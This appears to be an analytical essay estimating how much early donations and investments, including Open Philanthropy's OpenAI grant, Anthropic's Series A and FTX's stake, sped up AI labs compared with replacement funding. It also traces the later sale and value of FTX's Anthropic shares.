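In August 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, the manager of Musk's family office told Musk that he had withheld the usual quarterly donation of $5 million. Musk told him to keep withholding it. In September, Musk wrote that he would no longer fund OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. OpenAI says Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. It also says that Reid Hoffman, another early donor, covered the shortfall in funding for salaries and operations.

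At the end of 2017 OpenAI had about $6.8 million in cash and savings, less than three months' spending. Without Open Philanthropy's first $10 million, and with everything else unchanged, it would have run out of money in the second half of November. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, were then deciding whether to accept Musk's terms, which by that point included two more board seats. Musk was also urging them to merge OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, and the grant gave them more time to refuse.

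In practice OpenAI would have anticipated the problem. Hoffman might have given more, or the lab might have spent less. Altman, who testified that OpenAI was running "on a shoestring", might also have lent more than the $3.75 million he lent it early on and later forgave. But both men had already given money, and nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI turned down an outside donor because it didn't need the money.

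One of the few signs that more donations were available involves Open Philanthropy itself. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, then Musk's chief of staff, emailed him that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked" by the move towards a for-profit and had possibly offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. This account is third-hand, and no such gift appears to have followed. But it suggests that Open Philanthropy was a likely replacement when another donor dropped out, so without Open Philanthropy, OpenAI would have lost that potential funding as well as the $30 million.

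Brockman's notes from 6 November contain the best evidence for Moskovitz's view. Brockman wrote that OpenAI would need no more than $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". If that was true, the grant can't have sped up the research much at that point. However, Brockman seems to have been drafting what to tell Musk, and he had a reason not to look short of money to him. He also listed the founders' options in order, and the third was to quit and do something on their own. Moskovitz's "effectively 0%" refers to the chance that OpenAI would never have started, but the risk in late 2017 was that it would break up or end up inside Tesla.

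### From donations to Microsoft

After Musk stopped his gifts, donations to OpenAI rose by half in 2018 and its spending rose by 80%. The year's major donors included Hoffman's foundation, the video-game executive Gabe Newell, Amazon Web Services and Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm Alameda Research, according to *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, an update from the trial. This supports the replacement argument, since donors with no particular tie to effective altruism were still willing to give.

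But the same list includes Good Ventures, and Bankman-Fried also had ties to effective altruism, so some of the new money came from the same small circle. OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under half of that. Without a $20 million pledge from the year before, the total was only about $30 million.

At the end of 2018, OpenAI had about $19 million in cash and savings. Without the first two payments of the grant, and with nothing to replace them, it would have been roughly $1 million short. Some of the cash may not have been free to spend, because OpenAI also had $15.3 million in deferred revenue, which usually means money received but not yet earned. So Moskovitz is probably right that OpenAI would most likely have needed another fundraising round several months earlier, in late 2017 or during 2018.

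It is harder to judge how well that round would have gone. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand to handle objects, and its software beat a team of very strong players at the video game Dota 2. Brockman had predicted in his notes that after these two results the lab would be in a "totally diff world" for fundraising. His reasoning is close to the urn argument, except that he expected particular projects to succeed. A for-profit arm set up in early 2018 would have had to find investors before either result, though it might still have found them at a lower valuation.

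In 2019 OpenAI created a company with a cap on investors' profits so that it could quickly raise more money for computing and staff. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla then made an investment twice as large as any initial investment his firm had made before. According to Fortune (2026), he sent his own investors a letter apologising in advance and saying he realised how foolhardy it looked. Altman later wrote that Hoffman had "supported us in a moment where no one else would". OpenAI could raise commercial money once it had shares to sell, but apparently from very few people.

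Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion the same year, as Courthouse News reports. That was more than seven times the total donations the non-profit had received, and enough to cover 19 years of spending at the 2018 rate. No donor was going to match it. Musk had written in December 2018 that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and the OpenAI founders agreed. After Microsoft's investment, another $30 million from a foundation would have made little difference.

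When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI already had a trained team and a run of public results, which donations had paid for, so the investment doesn't show that Microsoft would have invested two years earlier. It also doesn't show that the grant was necessary for any of this, since a somewhat poorer OpenAI could still have produced most of those results. The Dota and robot-hand projects were already under way when Musk stopped paying, and a lab short of cash would probably have protected them and cut something else.

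If Open Philanthropy had refused the grant, others would perhaps have supplied around half of the money (r) during the first six months, and close to all of it by the end of 2019. If the chance that OpenAI would have closed (q) was between 0.02 and 0.1, and it would otherwise have been delayed by three to six months, the earlier model gives an expected setback to the field of between one and two and a half months, again using invented values for the field (L of 12 months and s of 0.25). The estimate leaves out what Karnofsky did on the board.

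### Musk's money

Musk gave regularly to OpenAI from December 2015 to May 2017, according to PBS, and paid rent on its offices until 2020. He was clearly motivated by the mission at first. In November 2015 he told Altman that AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, and he gave to a non-profit that could not pay him a return.

In June 2015 Altman had proposed a smaller plan that might have gone ahead without Musk's money. It would have started with seven to ten people in a spare building belonging to Y Combinator, the start-up programme he ran. He suggested that Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Moskovitz join him in overseeing it. Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz could each easily have afforded to replace Musk's $38 million. But in October Altman was still trying to get a commitment from Gates, and he expected nothing from Mark Zuckerberg, who had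 his own AI lab at Facebook. Two years later Musk complained that he had tried hard to persuade Gates, who had not even stopped by the office.

Altman's own $3.75 million would have paid for about four months at the 2016 rate of spending. He might have made it last longer with a smaller team, but good researchers were expensive. OpenAI paid Sutskever alone $1.9 million in 2016. OpenAI's founders could offer less than the big companies only if recruits believed in the project, and Musk's name and the billion-dollar pledge both helped persuade them. Musk also wrote to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who made sure OpenAI got one of the first units of a new supercomputer.

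Musk told the court, speaking of OpenAI, "Without me, it would not exist." Altman called him a "critical contributor", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman was defending against Musk's lawsuit and had little reason to flatter him, so his remark is stronger evidence. Neither remark distinguishes the effect of Musk's money from that of his reputation, and an anonymous donor of $38 million would have helped less with recruitment.

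A technology company would probably not have taken Musk's place in 2015. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and a company paying for AI researchers would have wanted them on its own staff. Hiring them would have kept them in the field, making the loss of the lab less serious, but it would not have produced OpenAI. A group of rich individuals giving a few million dollars each was a more realistic replacement, but the unpaid pledges suggest that such a group would have been hard to assemble.

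If q for Musk's founding money was between 0.2 and 0.4, and a replacement would have taken a year, the same model gives an expected setback of 4.8 to 6.6 months. This is roughly two to seven times the estimate for Open Philanthropy's grant, although Musk gave only about 25% more. The estimate is higher because Musk's money came first. By late 2017, OpenAI had a team and several promising projects, and Hoffman and others kept it going without Musk's $5 million per quarter.

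## Could Anthropic have raised its first round from ordinary investors?

Anthropic could probably have raised most of its first $124 million from ordinary investors, though it might have taken longer. Its founders were in a better position than DeepMind's in 2010, whom few investors knew, or OpenAI's in 2017, who had no shares to sell. But they wanted to do research first, which venture firms seldom funded, so they would probably have had to promise a product.

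### The round

Anthropic announced its Series A on 28 May 2021. The round raised about twice what DeepMind had raised in total as an independent company, and nearly as much as the $133.2 million in donations that OpenAI's non-profit received over six years. The Financial Times reported it under a headline about "record cash", and the EA Forum's entry on Anthropic cites that story.

Jaan Tallinn led the round. Anthropic named four other investors: James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which has since become Polaris Ventures. Akshita Singh's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, gives the valuation as $461 million. It's unclear whether this figure includes the new money. The investors bought about 27% of the company if it does and about 21% if it doesn't.

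None of the named investors is a large venture firm. But Anthropic also mentioned "others", and StartupIntros' *Series A funding round for Anthropic raising $120M in May 2021* (2021) lists a venture firm, Innovation Endeavors, and several more angel investors. Schmidt co-founded Innovation Endeavors, so the entry may reflect his own investment, and the database gets the size of the round slightly wrong. Still, venture capital may not have stayed out altogether.

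### Did the founders avoid venture firms, or the reverse?

Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table* reports that venture firms passed on Anthropic "for years" because they thought its unusual structure and its focus on safety over commercial products made it a bad investment. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO is a win for venture* adds that the company at first struggled to attract leading Silicon Valley investors, some of whom disliked how much capital it would need.

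However, the refusals and hesitations that can be dated came later, and at much higher prices. When Menlo Ventures considered its first investment in early 2023, Anthropic had no revenue but wanted a valuation of several billion dollars. Menlo found the company too young for its growth fund and too expensive for its venture fund, though it made a small investment anyway. A firm that hesitated at several billion dollars might have been willing to invest at $461 million. But by 2023 ChatGPT had shown that people wanted to use language models, and investors in 2021 had no such evidence.

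Refusals by famous firms are also weak evidence that a company could not raise money, because a company can get twenty refusals and still fill its round if one investor agrees to lead and a few others follow. The investment firm Iconiq declined to join Anthropic's Series E in early 2025, but Anthropic still raised $3.5 billion in that round. Iconiq changed its mind two months after declining and went on to lead the next round at about three times the valuation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s US$1.5 trillion debut rewrites venture capital’s playbook* reports that Sequoia Capital, one of the best-known venture firms, passed at lower prices and did not invest until early 2026.

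Anthropic found such an investor in 2023. Kate Clark reported in *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation* that Spark Capital was leading a $300 million investment. The round, Anthropic's first led by a venture firm, eventually reached $450 million. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark, urged her firm to invest while several others were more interested in OpenAI. One determined partner was apparently enough to secure the investment, but it's hard to say whether anyone like her would have backed Anthropic two years earlier.

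There is also some evidence that the founders preferred other investors to ordinary ones. In 2021 Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he was thrilled to have investors "that support us in this mission" and expected to concentrate on research. The praise means little, because chief executives usually praise new investors. His expectation about research is more informative, because a founder who had promised a venture firm quick revenue would have been unlikely to say that in public.

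One of Newcomer's sources says that Anthropic told investors it wanted to keep each venture firm's stake below 2%, so that no single investor had too much control. If the founders had applied that limit in 2021, each firm could have invested at most about $9 million at a valuation of $461 million, and filling the round would have taken 14 firms. But the founders may have adopted the limit later. The small stakes that venture firms hold today don't show what the founders would have allowed at the start either, because each new issue of shares reduces existing investors' percentages. An investor who bought 4% in 2021 and nothing afterwards would now own about 2% or less, by a rough calculation from the valuations of the later rounds.

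The founders still care a great deal about control. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes an arrangement that gives a founder-owned company 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The arrangement was made five years after the Series A, and the founders had far more bargaining power by then, so it is only weak evidence of what they insisted on in 2021.

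The two explanations are compatible. Founders who expect venture firms to demand a product may not approach them, and firms can't bid for a round that friends and acquaintances fill before the firms hear about it. There would then be few refusals to find, even though the founders were right about what most firms wanted. This seems the most likely account of 2021. If so, the lack of venture firms in the Series A is poor evidence about whether any would have invested if Tallinn had said no.

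### What the founders could offer

Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. The group included several of GPT-3's main developers. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, its 2020 language model, so the founders could have offered investors a simple plan to build a better model and sell access to it.

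They had also done much of the research on scaling laws. In a 2020 paper, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Dario Amodei and others found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as more computing power is used to train it. In their formula, the error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing, so ten times as much computing cuts the error by about 11%, provided the model and its training data grow to match.

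This was attractive to an investor because most research labs can't say what another $50 million will achieve, while these founders could predict fairly well how much it would reduce their model's error. They couldn't predict whether customers would pay for the improvement. The formula was also alarming, because it implied that each further step would cost ten times as much as the last. An investor who believed the founders had to expect a long series of ever larger rounds.

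Whether the price was reasonable depended on how valuable an AI lab could become. Suppose an investor at the Series A wanted to triple its money on average, and expected later rounds to halve its percentage of the company. At a valuation of $461 million, the required chance of success is:

chance = (3 × $461 million) ÷ (0.5 × final value)

The investor needed a 55% chance of success if success meant a company worth $5 billion, which is implausibly high for a new research lab, but just under 3% if it meant $100 billion. Matt Murphy, a partner at Menlo, told Wall Street Journal reporters, in the article Mint published, that even in 2022 or 2023, selling a company for $5 billion would have seemed "a massive outcome" to a venture firm. A firm that thought that way in 2021 had good reason to turn Anthropic down, even if it thought highly of the founders.

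In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion by Mint's figures. That is more than 3,000 times its Series A valuation. The early refusals look foolish in hindsight, but hardly anyone was using numbers like that in 2021.

Anthropic raised its first round in 2021, when investors put roughly $330 billion into American start-ups, about twice as much as in 2020, itself a record year. If Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf are right that very novel technologies need a hot market to get through their first years, this was an excellent time to raise money. But a $124 million first round was still large for an ordinary venture fund. A $500 million fund that backs 25 companies has an average of $20 million for each, so Anthropic would have needed several such funds or one of the large growth investors that were then moving into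 younger companies.

### What similar teams raised

Three other companies led by well-known AI researchers raised large rounds within a year of Anthropic's. The table uses the amounts that became public at the time.

| Company | Date | Amount | Main investors | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2021 | $124 million | Tallinn and other individuals | Research on large, reliable AI systems |
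| Cohere | September 2021 | $40 million | Index Ventures | Language models for other companies' software |
| Cohere | February 2022 | $125 million | Tiger Global | As above |
| Adept | April 2022 | $65 million | Addition, Greylock | An assistant that operates office software |
| Inflection | May 2022 | $225 million | Greylock and others | A conversational assistant for consumers |

Cohere's founders included Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most later language models. Two of his co-authors helped found Adept with David Luan, who had led engineering at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders had a record at least as good as either team's. This suggests that venture firms would fund such people, and that by early 2022 they would invest as much as Anthropic had raised.

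Inflection raised the most, but it is the weakest comparison. Its founders were DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind researcher Karén Simonyan, and Reid Hoffman, who was also a partner at Greylock. Greylock supplied part of the money, and few other start-ups could count on funding from a founder's own firm.

All three companies planned a product from the start, whereas Anthropic talked about prototypes and research. Their rounds are therefore good evidence that ordinary investors would have funded Anthropic's team, but much weaker evidence that they would have funded its plan. Cohere's first round in the table was also less than a third the size of Anthropic's and came four months later.

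The later rounds may not be independent of Anthropic's either. Once a group from OpenAI had raised $124 million, other researchers could ask for similar sums, and investors who had missed Anthropic had a reason to look at the next such team. If Tallinn's round encouraged later investors, the comparison overstates how much money would have been available without it. The effect was probably modest, because GPT-3 had already attracted plenty of attention and the venture market was booming.

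### If the mission-driven investors had stayed away

If Moskovitz alone had declined, Tallinn and the others could probably have covered his part, and almost nothing would have changed. Losing Tallinn would have been more serious because he led the round. The harder test is to remove Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research together, which leaves Schmidt, perhaps McClave, and whoever else the founders could find.

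In that case others might have supplied between half and four-fifths of the $124 million (r) within six months, and nearly all of it within a year if the founders had agreed to build a product. These estimates are judgements based on the record of Cohere and the others. They are higher than the estimates for DeepMind in 2010 or OpenAI in 2017, mainly because Anthropic had a famous team, shares to sell and a booming market all at once.

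Anthropic would most likely have started with less money. Suppose it had raised $40 million, as Cohere did. Anthropic had around 40 people by its Series B in April 2022. If each cost $400,000 a year, salaries and overheads would have taken $16 million, leaving $24 million for computing. With $124 million, the same team would have had $108 million for computing, four and a half times as much. If the lab had spent all the remaining money on training a single model, the scaling law implies that the model trained on the smaller budget would have had an error about 8% higher.

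That overstates the damage, since no sensible lab would spend all its money on one training run, and Anthropic could have raised more after its first results. But the company would have depended on its next investors sooner. Much of its early research aimed to understand how models work and make them more reliable, and a lab that has to impress investors within a year may put such research aside. The effect on safety research at the company could therefore be larger than the effect on the pace of AI, which would be small.

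Anthropic might instead have raised the full amount from venture investors at a lower price and given them more say. If the $461 million valuation included the new money, the company was worth $337 million before the round. At half that starting value, the same $124 million would have bought 42% of the shares instead of 27%. That is still less than a majority, and the investors would probably have received one or two board seats rather than control of the board. Razavi joined the board when Spark led the 2023 round, and she is still the only investor on it.

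Investors don't need a majority to influence a company that will soon need more of their money. According to Rajiv Singh's *Anthropic*, the founders had a working version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it because they feared starting a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT. A board with more commercial investors might well have pushed for an earlier release, and the public race between chatbots could have begun some months sooner. Replacing the mission-driven investors might therefore have sped up AI, even if Anthropic had raised the same amount of money. But the founders could have resisted such pressure, and the Series A investors' views on the decision are not public.

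If the founders had failed to raise a worthwhile amount in May 2021, they would have had about a year of good conditions to try again. The market weakened during 2022 and recovered for AI companies only after ChatGPT's release. By then, even an outsider could raise money for Anthropic. Sol Bier, whose tiny fund got its money from friends and family, raised $50 million to join the 2023 round, partly because larger investors had hesitated.

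Waiting until 2023 would have had other drawbacks. Some of the eleven people who had left OpenAI would have taken other jobs, and the lab would have entered a crowded market with no model of its own. It would have had little time for research before it had to compete, so it might have looked more like Cohere than like the Anthropic of 2021.

Anthropic's founders had already resigned from OpenAI by May 2021, so a failed round could not have kept them there, though it might have sent some of them back, or to Google or a university. They would have stayed only if they had doubted in 2020 that anyone would fund a new lab. Knowing that some wealthy people shared their concerns may have made it easier to leave, even before any of those people had promised money. There is no public evidence of how much this mattered.

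It isn't obvious whether AI would have advanced more slowly if they had stayed. OpenAI would have kept the people who built GPT-3 and might have released its next models earlier. But it would have had one fewer serious competitor, and Google might have felt less pressure to respond. The Amodeis could have argued for more caution inside OpenAI, but Sam Altman and the board would have made the final decisions.

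In the earlier model, q is the chance that Anthropic never gets going. Without the three mission-driven investors, q might be between 0.05 and 0.15, and if Anthropic does start, the delay might be between three and nine months. Using the same invented values for the field as before (L of 12 months and s of 0.25), the expected setback is between 1.3 and 3.7 months. If the founders would have done similar work elsewhere, so that the field lost only four months without Anthropic, the expected setback falls to between 0.9 and 2.5 months.

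This is close to the estimate for Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, although the round was four times as large. The model also excludes any change in the lab's product release dates. If venture investors had persuaded Anthropic to start selling Claude in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, that alone could have cancelled out the delay.

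## Would anyone else have supplied FTX's $500 million?

Probably no one else would have supplied the full $500 million at once in the spring of 2022. Ordinary venture investors might have put in between a quarter and a half of it, and only a cloud company seems likely to have matched the full amount. But Anthropic already had enough money to keep going, so without FTX it would most likely have grown more slowly for some months rather than closed.

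### The price and the payer

In April 2022 Anthropic, which had around 40 employees, announced a $580 million Series B, almost five times the size of its Series A the year before. It planned to spend the money on large-scale experimental infrastructure for studying the safety of computationally intensive models. Sam Bankman-Fried led the round. About $500 million came from FTX and its affiliates, and only about $80 million came from other investors.

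FTX's $500 million bought about 13.5% of Anthropic, according to HeadTopics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake*. That price valued Anthropic at about $3.7 billion, several times its Series A valuation, although it had no product on sale. FTX's stake had fallen to roughly 8% by 2024, after Anthropic issued more shares to other investors, and some accounts mistakenly give that figure as the share FTX originally bought.

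The buyer was Alameda Research, a trading firm 90% owned by Bankman-Fried, according to Dagens PS's *Bedragaren satsade kundernas pengar på Anthropic. Förlorade 372 miljarder*, which relays Financial Times reporting. Bankman-Fried had moved FTX customers' deposits to Alameda and spent them on property, political donations and investments, including Anthropic. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX was $8 billion short. He argued that he could have repaid everyone with more time. An appeals court rejected this defence in June 2026, ruling that he had defrauded the customers as soon as he moved their money, whatever he believed about paying it back.

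The high price matters for the replacement argument because a venture fund would have had to justify it to its own investors. Bankman-Fried was spending deposits he had no right to use, and nobody was checking whether a $3.7 billion valuation of Anthropic was sensible. An investor who valued the company at half as much would have paid $250 million for the same share.

FTX's shares carried no voting rights, and Bankman-Fried did not join the board. Dario Amodei has since said he saw enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried at a distance, even though they shared an interest in AI safety. Few venture firms would have put in $500 million without asking for some control. A large technology company might have accepted those terms, since Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by its strategic business partners.

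### Who else had that much money?

By the end of April 2022, the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, had fallen by more than a fifth from its peak the previous November. ChatGPT would not be released for another seven months. Investors were becoming more cautious, and they had little evidence that the public would pay for language models.

Bankman-Fried may not have made his decision in that market, though. HeadTopics dates the purchase to late 2021, while Semafor's *FTX’s big AI bet could help bail out customers*, from June 2023, puts it in the spring of 2022. Large deals can take months to complete, so both could be partly right. If he had turned Anthropic down in late 2021, the founders would have had a few months of the boom left to find someone else, but if he had withdrawn in April 2022, they would have been looking for money just as other technology companies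 were struggling to raise it.

Cohere, Adept and Inflection raised a total of $415 million between February and May 2022, which suggests what venture investors would have paid. That was less than FTX alone put into Anthropic, even though all three companies were planning products. If Anthropic could have raised between $125 million, as Cohere did, and $225 million, as Inflection did, in place of FTX's money, r would have been between 0.25 and 0.45 for the first six months. The upper figure is generous because Inflection could count on money from a co-founder's firm.

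Two of Anthropic's Series A investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, were rich enough to help. Anthropic did not name either of them among its Series B investors, but either might have invested if the company had been short of money. Still, $500 million was nearly 17 times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, and it would have been an extraordinary amount for one person to invest in a company with no revenue.

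A cloud company is the most plausible source of the whole $500 million. Microsoft agreed in 2019 to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, more than three years before ChatGPT, so at least one cloud company was willing to bet this much on a research lab. Cloud companies also have a reason to invest that venture funds lack, because the lab may spend much of the money renting their computers. Amazon had no comparable partnership with a frontier lab in early 2022. Google was a less obvious candidate because it already had DeepMind and Google Brain, but it invested in Anthropic about a year later.

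### What Anthropic would have done with less

Suppose Anthropic had spent $40 million of its $124 million Series A by April 2022, and the other investors had still put in their $80 million without FTX. Anthropic would then have had $164 million. Employing 100 people for two years, at $400,000 per person per year, would have left $84 million for computing. With FTX's $500 million as well, it would have had $584 million for computing, about seven times as much.

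If the lab had spent each of those budgets on training a single model, the founders' scaling law implies that the cheaper model's error would have been about 10% higher. In practice, the smaller budget would probably have meant fewer experiments and a longer wait before training a model as large as OpenAI's. It would also have held back the safety research the round was meant to pay for, since some of the behaviour Anthropic wanted to study appears only in large models.

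Selling a product earlier would not have replaced FTX's $500 million. Anthropic launched Claude in early 2023, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that its revenue for that year was just $41 million. That is about 8% of what FTX had invested, in a year when interest in chatbots was enormous. A product in 2022 could have helped only by persuading investors that customers existed.

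An earlier deal with a cloud company would have supplied the money but left Anthropic with less bargaining power. In 2023 Google and Amazon both wanted to invest, and Anthropic could take money from each. In the summer of 2022 it might have found only one of them interested, and that company could have asked Anthropic to use only its computers or to give it early access to the models.

### How long the wait would have been

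Anthropic's later fundraising is the best evidence about the delay. By June 2023 it had raised $750 million over several months, according to Semafor. Spark Capital led a round that raised $450 million of this, and the other $300 million probably came from Google's first investment. ABI, an association of bankruptcy professionals, reported the two later commitments.

| Investor | When | Amount | Months after the Series B |
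|---|---|---|---|
| Google, first investment | Around the start of 2023 | About $300 million | 8 to 10 |
| Spark Capital and others (Series C) | By June 2023 | $450 million | Up to 14 |
| Amazon | September 2023 | Up to $4 billion | 17 |
| Google, second investment | October 2023 | Up to $2 billion | 18 |

Within about 14 months, investors with no tie to effective altruism had supplied more than FTX did. They invested after FTX collapsed, when Anthropic could no longer ask its largest backer for more. Semafor reported that the company was valued at $4.6 billion including their investment, about a quarter more than at Bankman-Fried's price. ChatGPT had greatly raised investors' hopes since he invested, so few of them would probably have accepted his price in April 2022.

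Without FTX's money, a smaller Anthropic would still have attracted investors in 2023, although with less cash it would have had to accept worse offers. It had a famous team and was one of very few alternatives to OpenAI once ChatGPT appeared. The later investors may have been paying for a company that FTX's money had built, but Anthropic had a working version of Claude within months of the Series B, so its earlier funding had probably paid for much of the work.

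Waiting 8 to 14 months for the money would have delayed Anthropic by less than that, because it could have kept working in the meantime. At half its actual pace, it would have fallen 4 to 7 months behind. The chance of Anthropic closing, q, was probably 0.02 to 0.08, since it had money left and could have cut its spending. With the same invented values for the field as before (L of 12 months and s of 0.25), the expected setback is 1.2 to 2.6 months. That is about the same as the estimate for Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, although FTX's investment was nearly 17 times as large.

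These figures depend on ChatGPT being released when it was. OpenAI would presumably have released it with or without FTX's investment, so an estimate of what the money actually changed should include its release. But nobody deciding whether to fund Anthropic in April 2022 could have known it was coming. Someone who expected the market to stay weak might reasonably have put q at 0.15 and the delay at 12 months, which gives an expected setback of about 4.4 months.

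### The sale of FTX's stake

After FTX went bankrupt, its shares in Anthropic passed to the bankruptcy estate, which had to sell the company's assets to repay customers and other creditors. A Delaware court approved the sale procedures in February 2024, after the estate compromised with a group of customers who had objected.

The estate sold the shares in two batches. Court documents from March 2024, described in The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*, list 24 buyers for 29.5 million shares. The largest was ATIC Third International Investment, which paid about $500 million for 16.6 million shares. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* links ATIC to Mubadala, an investment company owned by the Abu Dhabi government. The trading firm Jane Street spent $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity spent about $44 million.

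By June the estate had sold the remaining 15 million shares for about $452 million. The venture fund G Squared bought 4.5 million of them, according to CryptoNewz's *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings*. Buyers in both batches paid about $30 a share, while FTX had paid about $11. The estate received $1.34 billion in total.

Many investors evidently wanted Anthropic shares in 2024, but by then the company had a product on the market and commitments of up to $6 billion from Amazon and Google. It had neither when Bankman-Fried invested. Opinion of the stake's value had changed quickly even since June 2023, when Semafor reported that it would probably sell for between $100 million and $1 billion. If opinion could change that much in a year, the 2024 price is a poor guide to what anyone would have paid in 2022.

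Cheques for $500 million were also rare among the buyers. In the first batch, only Abu Dhabi's ATIC wrote one, and the other 23 buyers averaged about $17 million each. Even after ChatGPT, replacing FTX with ordinary financial investors would have required a fund as large as Abu Dhabi's or many smaller ones.

Anthropic received none of the $1.34 billion because this was a secondary sale, and the money went to FTX's creditors. According to Dagens PS, most customers had got back all or nearly all of what FTX owed them by March 2026, with their claims valued in dollars on the day FTX failed. They did not share in Anthropic's later growth.

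That growth has been enormous. The table uses the share prices in Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* for the 2025 and 2026 funding rounds, and adjusts for Anthropic's ten-for-one share split in September 2026. Based on the count in iProUP's *FTX vendió su participación en Anthropic para pagar deudas*, the stake would be 445.4 million shares after the split.

| Event | Price per share | Value of FTX's original shares |
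|---|---|---|
| FTX's purchase | $1.12 | $0.5 billion |
| The estate's sales, March to June 2024 | $3.00 | $1.34 billion |
| Series E, March 2025 | $5.61 | $2.5 billion |
| Series F, September 2025 | $14.10 | $6.3 billion |
| Series G, February 2026 | $25.91 | $11.5 billion |
| Series H, May 2026 | $58.90 | $26.2 billion |
| Public offering, November 2026 | $83.00 | $37.0 billion |
| Market close, 3 December 2026 | $121.04 | $53.9 billion |

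The last price comes from UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start*. At that price, the stake would be worth $53.9 billion, about 40 times what the estate got for it and 108 times what FTX paid. Nobody could have sold that many shares at once without pushing the price down, and the price has been volatile. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the shares briefly traded at $73.85 on 25 November, which would have made the stake worth about $33 billion.

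## What does a hot capital market imply about one more dollar?

Investors and companies put about $1.6 trillion into AI between 2015 and 2024, more than 2,000 times the combined value of the OpenAI grant and Anthropic's first two rounds. That total doesn't show that somebody else would have made those payments, because much of the money came too late to help the labs and most of it went to companies that had little in common with them.

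### The yearly totals

The $1.6 trillion comes from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The table gives the figures from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) in billions of dollars and, for 2015 to 2024, each year's share of the ten-year total.

| Year | All corporate AI investment | Share of the 2015–2024 total | Private investment only |
|---|---|---|---|
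| 2013 | 14.6 | – | n/a |
| 2014 | 19.0 | – | n/a |
| **2015** | 25.4 | 1.6% | n/a |
| **2016** | 33.8 | 2.1% | n/a |
| **2017** | 53.7 | 3.4% | n/a |
| **2018** | 79.6 | 5.0% | 43.1 |
| **2019** | 103.3 | 6.5% | 58.2 |
| **2020** | 221.9 | 14.0% | 73.8 |
| **2021** | 360.7 | 22.7% | 145.4 |
| **2022** | 253.3 | 16.0% | 113.0 |
| **2023** | 201.0 | 12.7% | 104.3 |
| **2024** | 253.0 | 16.0% | 151.5 |
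| 2025 | 581.7 | – | 344.7 |

Private investment means venture capital and similar funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. The wider total adds acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. Acquisitions made up about 39% of that total from 2018 to 2024, and in 2021 and 2022 they exceeded private investment. The money in an acquisition goes to the previous owners, as in a secondary sale, so a large part of the total gave AI companies no cash to spend.

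The largest deal of 2022 was Microsoft's $19.8 billion purchase of Nuance, a speech-recognition company, as Quartz reported. It was worth 27 times the OpenAI grant and the two Anthropic rounds combined. Private investors also mostly backed applied companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2023* (2023) lists a $2.5 billion round for GAC Aion, a Chinese electric car maker, among the three largest private deals of 2022. The best-funded fields that year were health care, data management and financial technology. The money moved towards labs only later. In 2025, a category that combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance took $143 billion, about 42% of private investment.

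The series also leaves out a lot, because it covers only deals involving privately held AI companies and excludes companies' internal research, capital spending and public funding (Our World in Data, *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type*, 2026). It therefore omits Google's budget for DeepMind and the data centres that account for most of the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' capital spending at about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and over $210 billion in the same quarter of 2026. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026. At that rate, they spend $734 million, the value of the grant and the two rounds, in about nine hours.

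The older figures also keep changing. Quid, the firm that supplies the data, is constantly adding companies, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Quartz reported a 2022 total of $189.6 billion, and the figure for that year is now a third higher. None of this matters much, because the sum being compared with these totals is thousands of times smaller.

### The same money against two totals

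The $734 million is an upper limit for EA-linked money in these three payments, because it includes the Series A shares of Eric Schmidt and other investors with no known tie to the movement. Even so, it is only about 0.05% of the 2015–2024 total.

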